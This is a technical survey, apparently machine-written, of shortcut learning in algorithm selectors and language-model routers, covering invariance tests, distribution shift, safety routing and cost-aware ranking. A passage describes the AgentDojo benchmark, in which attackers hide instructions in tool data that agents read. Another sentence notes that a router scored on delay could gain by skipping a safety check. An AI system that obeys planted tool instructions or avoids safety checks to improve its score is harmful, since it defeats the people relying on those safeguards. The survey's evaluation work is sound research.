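Their field is black-box optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for the lowest value of a function and can learn about it only by trying points. The standard benchmark, COCO, has 24 problem classes. Each class contains many instances, which are mostly shifted versions of one function, and algorithms tend to perform similarly on all of them. Petelin and Cenikj took 15 instances of each class, 360 in all, and ran five algorithms 30 times on each to find their average ranks. They then trained a standard model, a random forest, to predict the ranks from one of three sets of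 features:

1. The standard set has 85 measurements of a function's shape, computed from a sample of points and the function's values there.
2. The deliberately uninformative set ignores where the points were. To make each feature, the researchers multiplied the function values by a randomly chosen constant, applied a randomly chosen operation such as a sine or a square, and took a summary such as the mean. They made as many of these as there were standard features.
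3. The last set has a single feature, the name of the problem class.

The error is the share of algorithm pairs that the model put in the wrong order. Five algorithms make ten pairs, so an error of 0.1 means one wrong pair per problem. The results below are for a random split, with instances of every class in both the training and test sets.

| Basis of the ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
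| Random order | about 0.5 |
| Each algorithm's mean rank in training | about 0.3 |
| Uninformative features | about 0.13 |
| Standard features | about 0.10 |
| Name of the problem class | about 0.05 |

The uninformative features did almost as well as the standard ones, and the class name beat both. The researchers then trained on 23 classes and tested on the remaining one. In this test, everything except random ordering did about equally well, so the features had no advantage over the mean ranks.

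Any feature that identifies the class lets the model recall how the algorithms did on that class. Petelin and Cenikj compare this to a well-known image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in most of the wolf photographs. They argue that, under a random split, a score between that of the mean ranks and that of the class name is not evidence that a selector has found anything important about the problems.

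Whether the class name is a shortcut depends on which problems the selector will be used on. If every future problem came from the same 24 classes, recalling results by class would be a good method, just as a table with one model per task type can be a good router. The held-out result is also weaker evidence against the standard features than it appears. Petelin and Cenikj concede that COCO isn't ideal for this kind of test because its classes are too few and too different from one another. They also warn that a feature set isn't necessarily useless just because it does no better than their uninformative one.

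A second experiment exposed a problem that even testing on held-out classes did not reveal. The model predicted how far from the true minimum each algorithm would end up, using only the range of the sampled function values. Its squared error on held-out classes was at most a tenth of that of a baseline that always predicted the training average, but it ranked the algorithms no better. Every algorithm ends up further from the minimum on functions with large values, so knowing the scale improves all the predictions without helping to choose an algorithm.

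The same thing can happen in a language-model router. Write the quality of model i on request x as

qᵢ(x) = h(x) + dᵢ(x)

where h(x) is how easy the request is for all the models and dᵢ(x) is what is particular to model i. A router that learns only h(x) can predict correctness well, but h(x) is the same for every model and drops out when the selector compares them. Developers should therefore judge features by the choices they lead to, because a lower prediction error may change no choices at all.

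### The Rubber Ruler Test

Holding out whole classes changes the problems as well as the cues, so a drop in performance could have several causes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) introduces the Rubber Ruler Test, which changes the cues but not the right answer.

One test of a selector's features uses algorithms that only compare values. CMA-ES, a widely used optimiser, tries a batch of points, ranks them by function value and moves its search towards the best-ranked ones. A strictly increasing transformation changes the values but keeps their order. Cubing, for example, turns values of 1, 2 and 10 into 1, 8 and 1,000. The ranking of the first batch is unchanged, so with the same random seed CMA-ES chooses the same second batch, and so on until the run ends. Many features change, however, such as how lopsided the sampled values are.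 If a selector's predictions get worse after the transformation, it must have relied on information that the algorithms don't use.

The researchers trained a model on 2,400 instances to predict how often CMA-ES would beat Nelder–Mead, another comparison-based algorithm. They applied a random stretching to each of 240 test instances and reran both algorithms. The stretching didn't change the algorithms' relative performance on any of the 240. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

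With all 59 features, R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23 after the stretching. With only the 36 features that stretching cannot affect, it was 0.45 both before and after. The full model also had those 36 features, but it still relied on the ones that stretching does affect. Four more random stretchings gave R² values that were lower still, between −0.04 and 0.13. The features were computed from function values already rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is the field's usual precaution, but it evidently was not enough.

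Tanaka and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to replace the function values with their ranks before computing any feature, which removes all the information the algorithms don't use. R² was then 0.66 on both the original and the stretched instances, 0.19 lower than the ordinary features achieved on the originals. The second was data augmentation, in which they added a stretched copy of every training instance and ran the algorithms on it. This raised R² for the ordinary features to 0.58 on stretched instances but lowered it by 0.06 to 0.11 on the originals. Adding the same number of new, unstretched instances did not produce this gain, so the benefit came from breaking the link between the cue and the result.

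Neither remedy always works. Some algorithms use the values themselves, so stretching changes how they perform. For a pair of these, ranks alone left R² below zero on stretched instances, and augmentation raised it only to about 0.1 while lowering it on the originals by as much as 0.31. All these tests used the same 24 functions for training and testing. When whole functions were held out of training, R² was −0.16 or lower regardless of the remedy. A selector can therefore pass the Rubber Ruler Test and still fail on unfamiliar problems.

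Stretching affected the selector's choices less than the fall in R² suggests. In a pool of six algorithms, the selector with ordinary features beat the best fixed algorithm, chosen on training data, 70% of the time before stretching and 60% after. With rank-based features, the figures were 65% and 62%.

### Cues that language-model routers follow

Routers for language models also seem to depend heavily on where a question came from. After stripping the wrappers, Lu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the router's embedding with 128 simple counts of surface properties such as digits, capital letters, brackets and line lengths. Averaged over four benchmarks, a router using these counts scored 76.43%, compared with 76.41% for the best router using embeddings and 73.50% for the best single model. Embeddings from a model with 72 billion parameters were hardly better than those from one with half a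 billion.

The counts also distinguish the source datasets, since one is full of numbers and short lines while another has accented letters. The scores may have a harmless explanation, that brackets indicate code and some models are better at code, but they are equally consistent with the router having learned to recognise datasets. We can't tell which from the scores, because all four benchmarks use questions from the same sources in training and test.

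Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 benchmark questions. They measured how far a question's source determined its route, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). Thirteen of the 14 settings scored between 0.36 and 0.79.

A high value can be reasonable, because some sources are harder than others and may warrant a stronger model. The more informative measure uses pairs of questions from the same source. It is the share of pairs in which the harder question went to the stronger model, minus the share in which the easier one did, excluding ties, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The commercial settings scored between −0.12 and 0.21, and most were indistinguishable from zero. A router that the researchers built to follow difficulty depended on the source about as much (0.36 to 0.48) but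 scored 0.29 to 0.53 within sources, so the low scores were avoidable.

Following the source can still improve a router's test results. vLLM Semantic Router, which depended on the source most, assigns a model to each category by design. The researchers had set it up with training data from the same categories as the test. Of the commercial routers, it also came closest to the baseline, a random mix of two well-chosen models at the same cost. The class name had the same advantage in the optimisation experiment.

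Wang and colleagues measured the effect of removing that advantage. They trained a model to predict difficulty and scored how well it ranked questions, again from −1 to 1. When they left the test question's category out of training, the score over all questions fell from 0.59 to 0.12, but among questions from the same source it fell only from 0.39 to 0.28. Most of the loss was therefore in predicting how hard each source is on average. The comparison exaggerates the fall somewhat, because the results with a category left out came from eight separately trained predictors whose scales may not match.

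Answer length also affects routing, though not always because the router uses it as a shortcut. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder, yet in five of the 14 settings the router sent them to cheaper models. A cost penalty alone can cause this, because an expensive model costs most when its answer is long.

Single words can also change a route. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, added words associated with mathematics or programming to requests about writing, science and role play that had gone to the weaker model. On average, this changed 98% of the routes. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the language a request is written in, and Wang and colleagues used only English questions.

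### A rewriting test for routers

The Rubber Ruler Test can be applied to language models if we can find changes to a request that don't affect which model is the right choice. Rewording is the obvious candidate, and researchers already count how often it changes the route. *RouterArena* tests typing errors, synonyms, altered grammar and paraphrases. Huot and colleagues add irrelevant chatter, such as a remark about the weather.

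The study's most stable router asks a language model to choose from a list of the pool's members. With a pool of 11 models, it kept the same route for about 60% of rewrites, compared with about 9% expected from random choice. A router that always picks the same model would score 100%, so consistency alone is not a useful goal. The kind of rewrite made little difference, and a typing error was about as disruptive as a full paraphrase. Nearest-neighbour routers did far worse on pools of invented specialists, each always right in its own subject and always wrong elsewhere. Their accuracy was high on the original questions but nearly random on the rewrites. Real models overlap much more, so the drop would probably be smaller with them.

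These tests assume that the best model stays the same when the wording changes. In optimisation this follows from the mathematics, but in language the assumption often fails. One example rewrite from Huot and colleagues turns a question about a sore throat into one about "the pain of a sore". Even a rewrite that keeps the meaning can change how well models answer. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points, although some wrong answers became right.

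Chance also affects which model scores best on a question. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave six models five rewrites of each question and sampled five answers to each rewrite. The best-scoring model changed from one sample to another on 97% of the questions in a hard science benchmark, and on about 65% in benchmarks of mathematics and reading comprehension. In science and mathematics, more of the variation came from sampling repeated answers to the same wording than from rewording the question.

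A sound version of the test therefore has to run the models again on the new wording, several times each. No published study combines that with counting changed routes, so the following procedure is a proposal:

1. Choose the suspected cue, such as a benchmark wrapper, and write a version of each test request without it. Have someone confirm that the correct answer is the same.
2. Run every model in the pool several times on both versions, and record how often each is right.
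3. Set aside the requests on which any model's success rate has clearly changed, and report how many there were.
4. Route both versions of the rest and count the changed routes. Route the original wording twice as well, because some routers vary by themselves.
5. Work out what the changes cost.

The cost in the last step is

L = (1/n) Σ [ p(r(x), x′) − p(r(x′), x′) ]

where x is an original request, x′ is its rewrite, r is the router's choice, p(m, x′) is how often model m is right on the rewrite, and n is the number of requests. If a new route is better than the old one, it counts as a gain.

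In an invented example, a router divides 200 requests between two models. Removing the wrapper changes 60 routes, or 30%. For 40 of these requests, the change does no harm because the two models are equally good. For the other 20, the router switches from a model that is right 90% of the time to one that is right 50% of the time. The expected loss is 20 × 0.4 = 8 correct answers, or 4 percentage points of accuracy. Adding a remark about the weather changes only 10 routes, all between equally good models. The wrapper is therefore a cue worth removing, while small talk can stay in the router's input.

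Step 3 needs many runs. With ten runs per model, the estimate of a true 50% success rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so only large changes are detectable on a single request. Averages over the whole set are more reliable. Discarding requests also biases the sample towards requests that every model always gets right or always gets wrong, where routing matters least, so it is worth calculating L over the discarded requests too.

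Both remedies from optimisation have counterparts here. Stripping wrappers and making the layout uniform removes the cue from the input, as using ranks does, while training on rewrites corresponds to augmentation. Lai and colleagues averaged each model's results over rewrites and repeated answers, with a penalty for inconsistent models, and trained seven kinds of router on these averages instead of single results. The routers' scores, which combine quality with cost, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 and improved in 40 of 42 comparisons, mostly by a few hundredths. The method needs up to 25 answers per model and question instead of one, although nine gave nearly the same benefit. The tests used the same three datasets as the training, so the gain may not extend to unfamiliar requests.

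### What a route reveals about the request

A router's choice of model can also leak information about the question. If a router sends medical questions to one model and programming questions to another, anyone who learns which model answered can guess the topic. They might identify the model from an itemised bill, a characteristic delay or a recognisable writing style, even if they cannot read the question.

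The number of models in the pool limits how much each request can leak. A choice between two equally used models carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one of eight equally common subjects takes three. Larger pools can reveal more, and so can a series of requests from the same person. Wang and colleagues found that the chosen model depended strongly on source, which suggests that many commercial routes carry information about the subject. But they recorded the chosen models directly, so they didn't measure how well an outsider could work out the route from price or delay. An operator who handles sensitive requests can limit the exposure by charging one price for the whole pool and keeping the model's name out of shared logs.

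## Testing on requests unlike the training data

A router with sound features can still fail under distribution shift, when the requests it receives differ from its training data. The models in the pool can also change while the requests stay the same.

Real requests vary widely. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million messages to OpenAI models, across months, user groups and places. One of its overlap scores, which falls towards 0 as two sets of prompts diverge, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later months and 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. Small models fine-tuned on one set of prompts and tested on another lost, on average, 73% of comparisons with models fine-tuned on data that matched the test. None of these models was a router, but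 a router trained on one customer's requests could face a similar shift when it starts serving another customer.

### What can change and what it breaks

| Change | What goes wrong | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | The router has no results for any model on such requests, so every quality estimate is a guess | Prices |
| New mix of known topics | The total cost and the best fixed model can change | Quality estimates within each topic |
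| Model updated | Estimates for that model may be wrong on every topic | Estimates for the other models |
| Model added | The router has no estimates for it and never picks it | Choices among the old models |
| Model removed | Its requests need another model | Estimates for the remaining models |
| Model repriced | The cost penalty uses the wrong price | Quality estimates |

A change in the mix of requests can make a router more valuable. In the earlier pool, model A answers 80% of programming requests and 40% of legal ones correctly, while model B does the reverse. If 80% of requests concern programming, A alone scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72%, and a router that always recognises the subject scores 80%. If the mix reverses, A falls to 48% and the router still scores 80%. But B's share of requests rises from 20% to 80%, which raises the bill if B is the more expensive model. *Drift-Aware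 LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) warns of this problem in services where the mix varies by hour, product and customer group. A router that is accurate on average can then spend a limited budget on the wrong requests.

A new topic harms routing more. If medical requests start to arrive, the training data doesn't show whether model A or model B handles them better. The router's choice is then a guess, but so is an operator's choice of a single fixed model, so a fair test has to measure how well both choices do on the new requests.

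### Safety routing on held-out categories

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) made this comparison for routers that try to pick the model least likely to produce harmful output. Its main data are answers from 44 models to 393 requests in seven categories, taken from HELM Safety, a public collection of model results. Two automated judges had scored every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if either judge rated it harmful. A model's harm is the share of requests on which it gave a harmful answer, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

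The router has one small predictor per model, which estimates from the words of a request how likely that model is to answer harmfully. It then blends this estimate with the model's average:

sᵢ(x) = w pᵢ(x) + (1 − w) p̄ᵢ

Here pᵢ(x) is the predicted risk of using model i on request x, and p̄ᵢ is that model's average predicted risk. The router picks the model with the lowest score. It relies entirely on the individual request when w = 1, but always picks the same model when w = 0 because it ignores the request. Bhatti and Vaddina tuned w on training data.

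The evaluation used random splits and splits that held out whole categories, with five rounds of each so that every request was used for testing once.

They also used two baselines, the fixed model with the least harm on the training requests and the one with the least harm on the test requests, chosen in hindsight. The hindsight gap is the difference in harm between the two on the test requests. For pools of 2, 3, 5 and all 44 models, the gap was 0.003 to 0.030 under random splits and 0.045 to 0.113 with categories held out.

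The results below come from a separate run with categories held out, so the gap for two models differs slightly.

| Models in pool | Harm of fixed model chosen in hindsight | Harm of fixed model chosen on training data | Harm of tuned router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.230 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 44 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.082 |

The router does worse than the hindsight baseline at every pool size, but on average it does better than the training-data baseline at every pool size. Someone who reported only the first comparison would conclude that routing had added harm. With 44 models, even a perfect router could not beat the hindsight baseline, only tie with it, because in each round at least one model gave no harmful answers. Over all 393 requests, every model gave some harmful answers, and the safest had a harm of 0.033.

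Part of the hindsight gap is luck in the test scores, as with any baseline chosen on test data. The rest arises because the training requests pointed to the wrong model. Bhatti and Vaddina prove that the expected harm from this second cause is at most

√(ln k / 2m) + 2Δ

where k is the number of models, m is the number of training requests, and Δ is the largest change in any model's expected harm between the training and test categories. (The proof assumes that requests are independent draws.) More training data from the old categories shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second. For pools of two, the training data picked the less safe model 6% of the time under random splits, and the mistake then cost 0.04 on average. With categories held out, it happened 21% of the time and cost 0.20.

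### Why the router stopped routing

The router's predictions also got worse. Bhatti and Vaddina measured them by AUROC, which is the probability that, for a given model, a randomly chosen request that drew a harmful answer has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one that did not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average over the 44 models was 0.856 under random splits and 0.651 with categories held out.

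This is probably because a request's words reveal its category, and each model fails more often in some categories than in others. Like the class name in the optimisation experiment, the category is useful as long as the same categories keep arriving. Under random splits, the router beat even the hindsight baseline at every pool size, by 0.015 to 0.036. A much larger text encoder, with eight billion parameters, raised the held-out AUROC only to 0.690.

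With categories held out, tuning almost always set w to zero. The router used more than one model within a round in only 0.5% of the pools of two drawn, and never in larger pools. Under random splits, it used more than one in 59% to 100% of pools. The router's average advantage in the table therefore comes almost entirely from choosing one fixed model by average predicted harm instead of average observed harm. In the median case, it picked the same model as the baseline and gained nothing.

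A simple identity shows where a router's gains or losses come from:

excess harm = share of requests moved × harm added per moved request

Excess harm is the router's harm minus the baseline's. A request is moved if the router sends it to a different model than the baseline does. Only moved requests affect excess harm, because all others get the same answer either way.

In the 44-model pool, the router chose the same model as the training-data baseline in three of the five rounds. In the other two, which contained 146 of the 393 requests, it moved every request to a different fixed model. Counting each round equally, it moved 0.4 of the requests, and each moved request changed harm by −0.077 on average:

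0.4 × (−0.077) = −0.031

Harm fell by about three percentage points, but no request-by-request routing took place, and the whole advantage rests on two choices of model.

The second factor changes sign when measured against the hindsight baseline, so each moved request appears to add 0.102 of harm. Bhatti and Vaddina first concluded from such a comparison that the router's predictions pointed the wrong way exactly when it acted on them, but they withdrew that claim after correcting the baseline.

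### Agents that meet the attack after routing

A router that chooses an agent's model at the start of a task is also limited because it chooses before any tool returns data. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, an attacker hides instructions in that data, so the router has to predict which model would resist an attack that is not yet in its input.

Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that a perfect router, which picks the safest model for every task before it begins, would reduce harm by at most 1.8 percentage points compared with a fixed model chosen on training data. Compared with a fixed model chosen in hindsight, the reduction would be about 1 point. In one pool of five configurations, a predictor reached an AUROC of 0.884, but tuning set w to zero in all five rounds, so the router did not use information about individual requests.

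The bound is low partly because one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already had near-zero harm (0.002). Even a perfect router can add little when one model is so much safer than the rest. The benchmark cannot show how much routing would help if each model resisted attacks that succeeded against the others. The main comparison also covers only one of 15 attack families, because the others lacked results for most models. The bound does not apply to a system that changes models partway through a task.

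### How widely the result holds

The hindsight gap can never be negative, so only its size is informative. Bhatti and Vaddina tested whether shift enlarges it elsewhere, using seven sets of safety data, including the first one. They had written down beforehand that a set would pass if the 95% interval for the held-out gap minus the random-split gap lay above zero. Three of the seven passed. The figures below are for pools of two models.

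| Safety data | Models | Hindsight gap, random split | Hindsight gap, groups held out | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, main set | 44 | 0.0026 | 0.0454 | Yes |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 0.0036 | 0.0076 | Yes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 0.0002 | 0.0053 | Yes |
| HarmBench | 19 | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | No |
| HELM Safety, XSTest prompts | 44 | 0.0022 | 0.0044 | No |
| HELM Safety, simple safety tests | 44 | 0.0074 | 0.0064 | No |
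| XSTest, human labels | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | No |

Bhatti and Vaddina later added a second test, which shuffled the group labels, and the HarmBench result passed it. But the effect is large only in the main set. In the last three sets, some models had no recorded harm, which left little room for a gap. Bhatti and Vaddina had predicted a gap of at least 0.02 on AIR-Bench and found about a quarter of that.

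Even in the main set, removing the 100 requests in the copyright category cuts the difference between held-out and random splits from 0.041 to 0.011. The choice of judge matters too. With all 44 models and categories held out, the gap is 0.113 if an answer counts as harmful when either judge labels it so, 0.092 with only the Llama-based judge, and 0.012 with only the GPT-based judge. For small pools, the gap grows under shift with either judge alone.

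The size of the gap in one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the gap in another. Routers should be tested on both kinds of split, because the same router was clearly useful on one and barely routed at all on the other.

### Routers that are reported to hold up better

A router might transfer better if its inputs described what a request requires instead of its topic. Two recent designs try this in different ways.

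*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that uses prefill activations, the numbers a language model computes while reading the whole prompt, before it writes anything. An open model reads the request, and a small network converts its activations at the last piece of the prompt into a probability of success for each model in the pool. The open model need not be in the pool, so the method also works for closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see. The router scored 10.9 percentage points above the best single model in a pool of 11 leading models, closing 45.6% of the oracle gap, and 1.2 points above the best single model in a mixed pool of nine large and small models.

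They ran two shift tests on the mixed pool. In one, they trained the routers on science and engineering questions and tested them on humanities and social science questions from the same exam. In the other, they left Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, out of the training data and tested on it. The changes in brackets compare each router with a version whose training data included the missing material.

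| Router | Accuracy on held-out subjects (change in points) | Accuracy on removed benchmark (change in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill activations | 88.15% (−0.74) | 32.90% (−11.43) |
| One joint predictor for all models | 87.24% (−1.26) | 30.86% (−12.08) |
| Separate predictor for each model | 86.53% (−0.40) | 12.82% (−26.20) |
| Graph-based | 85.61% (−5.68) | 32.90% (−17.06) |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.36% (−0.43) | 23.43% (−6.37) |
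| Matrix factorisation | 81.87% (−4.11) | 19.02% (−22.61) |

The separate predictors and nearest neighbours lost less than the 0.74 points that Varshney and colleagues call the smallest loss of any router. The activation router had the highest accuracy on the held-out subjects. On the removed benchmark it tied with the graph-based router, but its predictions ranked requests better than any other router's, with an AUROC of 0.637 against at most 0.554.

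Neither test compared the routers with a fixed model, so the results do not show whether any of them was still worth using. A small loss is also easier to achieve when the choice of model matters little, and the nine models disagreed on only 35% of the questions in this pool. The comparison versions may also have trained on some of the 3,503 humanities and social science test questions, because the study normally set aside only about 2,170 questions for testing. That would have given those versions an unfair advantage and made the reported losses larger than the true ones.

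*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) describes each request using 16 explicit questions. Eight have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the task needs mathematics, and eight have four levels, such as how many requirements the answer must satisfy at once. A separate model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, which gives 8 + 8 × 4 = 40 numbers, and a learned predictor uses these to predict each model's expected score. The description does not refer to any model in the pool, so an operator can keep it when the pool changes.

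The test used the same pool of 20 small models and 15 datasets as LLMRouterBench. The router averaged 72.64% when every dataset was represented in training, against 69.23% for the best fixed model. It averaged 67.02% when the test dataset was missing from training, and 65.66% when a whole domain such as mathematics or code was missing. A general text embedding did slightly better in these two tests, at 67.29% and 67.31%, but all four scores are below that of the best fixed model. Perifanis and colleagues describe the approach as competitive under shift because other inputs gave similar scores.

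The 69.23% was chosen in hindsight, as the score of the model that did best on all the data. It is probably still a fair baseline for the dataset test. Bhatti and Vaddina left out one dataset at a time from a slightly wider selection of the same benchmark, and the best fixed model of the full pool never changed, so an operator choosing on the remaining datasets would probably have picked the same model. For missing domains, the fair baseline might be lower.

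The explicit questions also show why a router may not detect that it has no basis for its choice. If mathematics is missing from training, a request can still be described with great confidence as needing several steps of exact calculation, but the router has no record of how the 20 models perform on such requests. Perifanis and colleagues tried rejecting requests whose descriptions were uncertain, with a cutoff set on familiar data. On unfamiliar domains the rule rejected about 3% of requests and raised accuracy from 65.32% to 65.38%.

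In algorithm selection, the optimisation selectors described earlier also lost their advantage on unseen classes of function. In both fields, knowledge of which option is good on average has transferred to new kinds of problem much better than knowledge of which option suits a particular problem.

### When the pool changes

A router can fail even on familiar requests if the pool has changed. Besides the unannounced model updates mentioned earlier, prices can change. *ParetoBandit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI cutting GPT-4o's input price by about half in 2024. Its survey of earlier work found no published router whose developers had systematically tested it against a drop in model quality or a price change after release. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) reports that routers specialise in the pool and workload they were built for, and that a change in either usually means collecting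 new results and training again.

A price change is the easiest to handle. Suppose a strong model costs 10 units per request, a weak one costs 1, and the cost weight λ is 0.02. The router should use the strong model when its expected advantage in quality exceeds 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. If the strong model's price halves to 5, the cutoff should fall to 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. A router with the old price will keep sending requests to the weak model when the strong model's expected advantage is between 0.08 and 0.18. If the price is a separate number in the formula, the operator can correct it. If the developer trained the router on labels or rewards that included cost, the old price is built into the router's parameters, and the developer needs to retrain it.

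Adding a model requires measuring its performance, but doesn't always require a new router. *Federate the Router* (2026) withheld three models from training and added them later, measuring each on 10% of the prompts. One of its routers has a separate output for each model, so only the new outputs needed training. The other, a clustering router, needed no retraining. Both achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and cost after the models were added. Moslem and Kelleher note that EmbedLLM's router, which learns a compact description of each model, needs retraining when a model joins, while ICL-Router needs only the new model's results on a representative set of requests.

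*LatentRouter* (2026) reports that, in tests of a router for models that handle both images and text, removing the strongest model reduced quality the most and removing the cheapest had little effect. Some of the loss from removing the strongest model is unavoidable, because even a perfect router would do worse without it.

Another approach is to route to a level of capability and choose the specific model later. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) labels each step of an agent's task with one of four tiers instead of a model, so that the labels remain usable when the pool changes. However, a step gets a tier's label if any one model in that tier can handle it, so the label does not guarantee that a replacement model in the same tier can handle it too.

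An unannounced model update is the hardest change to detect, because a drop in quality could also come from harder requests or worse routing. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* recommends running some of the same prompts through every approved model. If one model now does worse on prompts it used to answer well, the model has changed. If every model does as well as before, the cause is more likely the new requests or how the router assigns them.

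### A test procedure

Bhatti and Vaddina recommend naming the held-out groups in advance, fixing the baseline on training data, reporting the hindsight baseline separately and publishing the results for each request. The procedure below builds on that advice by adding tests for new mixes and changes in the pool.

1. **List the changes to expect.** Decide which topics, customers, regions or months could be new after release, and group the requests accordingly. Keep repeated requests in the same group.
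2. **Hold out one group at a time.** Refit the router without it, including its vocabulary, clusters and settings, and choose the best fixed model again from the remaining groups. Run a random split of the same requests for comparison.
3. **Report every group separately.** An average can hide a single category that accounts for most of the effect, as copyright did in the HELM data.
4. **Count the moved requests and the models used.** If the router serves one model throughout a held-out group, report its result as a choice of fixed model. Otherwise, use the identity to separate how often the router departs from the baseline from how much each departure helps or harms.
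5. **Recalculate the results for other mixes.** If πₜ is the expected share of topic t and aₜ is the router's accuracy on it, overall accuracy is Σ πₜaₜ. The same sum with costs gives the new bill. This needs no new model runs, but it assumes that requests within each topic stay similar.
6. **Change the pool.** Remove each model in turn. Withhold one and add it back with a small set of results. Double and halve a price, and replace one model's stored results with those of another version. Score the router before and after any refitting.
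7. **Test the fallback on groups that played no part in setting it.** A rule that sends unfamiliar requests to a fixed model is useful only if it recognises them.
8. **Weigh the results by how common unfamiliar requests will be.** If u is their share, the router's expected gain over the fixed model is

(1 − u) × gain on familiar requests + u × gain on unfamiliar requests

The router from Perifanis and colleagues gained 3.41 points on familiar datasets and lost 2.21 on held-out ones, so it breaks even when u, the share of unfamiliar requests, is 3.41 / (3.41 + 2.21), or about 61%. An operator who expects one request in ten to be unfamiliar would gain about 2.8 points. When whole domains are missing from the training data, the loss is 3.57 points and the break-even share falls to about 49%. An average over all requests is not enough for a safety router, which should have to pass on the held-out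 groups alone, because the unfamiliar requests may be the most dangerous ones.

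## Setting the cost penalty, budget and threshold

Even with usable quality estimates, a router's operator has to decide how much a better answer is worth. In the basic formula, that decision is λ, the weight on cost. An operator who values a correct answer at v dollars can set λ = 1/v, which makes the formula maximise expected value minus cost. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) gives average prices of 3.19 cents per request for GPT-4 and 0.13 cents for Mixtral-8x7B on RouterBench, a collection of stored answers from 11 models. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, GPT-4 is worth the extra 3.06 cents only when it is at least 3.06 / 50 ≈ 6 percentage points more likely to be right.

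An operator who doesn't know v has to try out values of λ, a budget or a threshold on past requests.

### What one score hides

If the cost penalty λ is 0.1, a wrong answer that costs 1 unit scores 0 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.1, the same as a correct answer that costs 11 units (1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.1). Treating the two as equally good may be acceptable for a film recommendation but not for a drug dose. If the cost term includes the delay from a safety check, a router can improve its score by avoiding the check. Evaluators should therefore report quality and cost separately, even when the router combines them.

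### Why a looser budget favours the strongest model

Some routers take a budget per request instead of λ. They discard every model whose predicted cost exceeds the budget and pick the highest-scoring model that remains. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found that as the budget grew, several routers ended up sending nearly every RouterBench request to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An oracle that breaks ties by choosing the cheaper model used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

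No real router could match that figure, because the oracle picks the cheapest model whenever every model would be wrong. But the gap is very large, and it persisted on the routers' own training requests, so unfamiliar questions don't explain it.

A router can overpay without any gain in quality only when models with different prices tie on quality. Such ties occurred on 94.7% of requests in RouterBench, 93.2% in MMR-Bench and 97.0% in RouterEval. The share was 14.2% in MixInstruct, which grades answers on a continuous scale, counting scores within 0.005 of each other as equal.

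To find out why routers settle ties in favour of the expensive model, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into two parts:

Sᵢ(x) = S̄ᵢ + rᵢ(x)

Here S̄ᵢ is model i's average score over all requests, and rᵢ(x) is the part specific to request x, which averages zero. They then measured how often the more expensive model scored higher using the full score or only one of its parts. No preference for either model would give 50%.

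| Type of router | Full score | Average only | Request-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

In the first three types, the router's preference for a model comes from that model's average score. This fits the routing plateau, where routers mostly learned which models are strong overall. A regression that barely distinguishes between requests predicts something close to each model's average, so it ranks the strongest model first on almost every request, including those a cheap model would handle equally well. A tight budget hides this by excluding the strongest model. Classifiers are the exception because their averages depend on how the designer labelled ties.

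A controlled experiment supports the explanation. Random noise in the scores produced no preference for expensive models. Small bonuses for models that were stronger in training raised the preference to between 68% and 79%, depending on the benchmark. Giving the same bonuses to randomly chosen models instead brought it back to about 50%.

Removing the averages would not solve the problem, since it often leads to more wrong answers. A router that used regression to predict quality minus cost also did poorly. In the main test, it did not match the strongest model's quality on any of the four benchmarks. With more training data, it matched that quality on three, but saved at most 3.3%.

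### A ranking remedy

Lai and colleagues propose EquiRouter, which learns to rank models instead of only predicting their quality. For every pair of models on a training request, the better one should rank higher if their quality differs by more than a tolerance δ. Otherwise the cheaper one should. If model i should outrank model j, the training penalty is

log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where s is the router's score. The penalty is close to zero when i is far ahead and grows when the order is wrong. Training also includes the usual error in predicting quality, and in use the budget still excludes models that cost too much.

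The results below give the lowest cost at which a router matched the strongest model's average quality, as a share of the cost of using that model for every query.

| Benchmark | EquiRouter | EquiRouter without the cheaper-first rule | Best other router |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 89.1% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| MMR-Bench | 87.8% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| MixInstruct | 95.2% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
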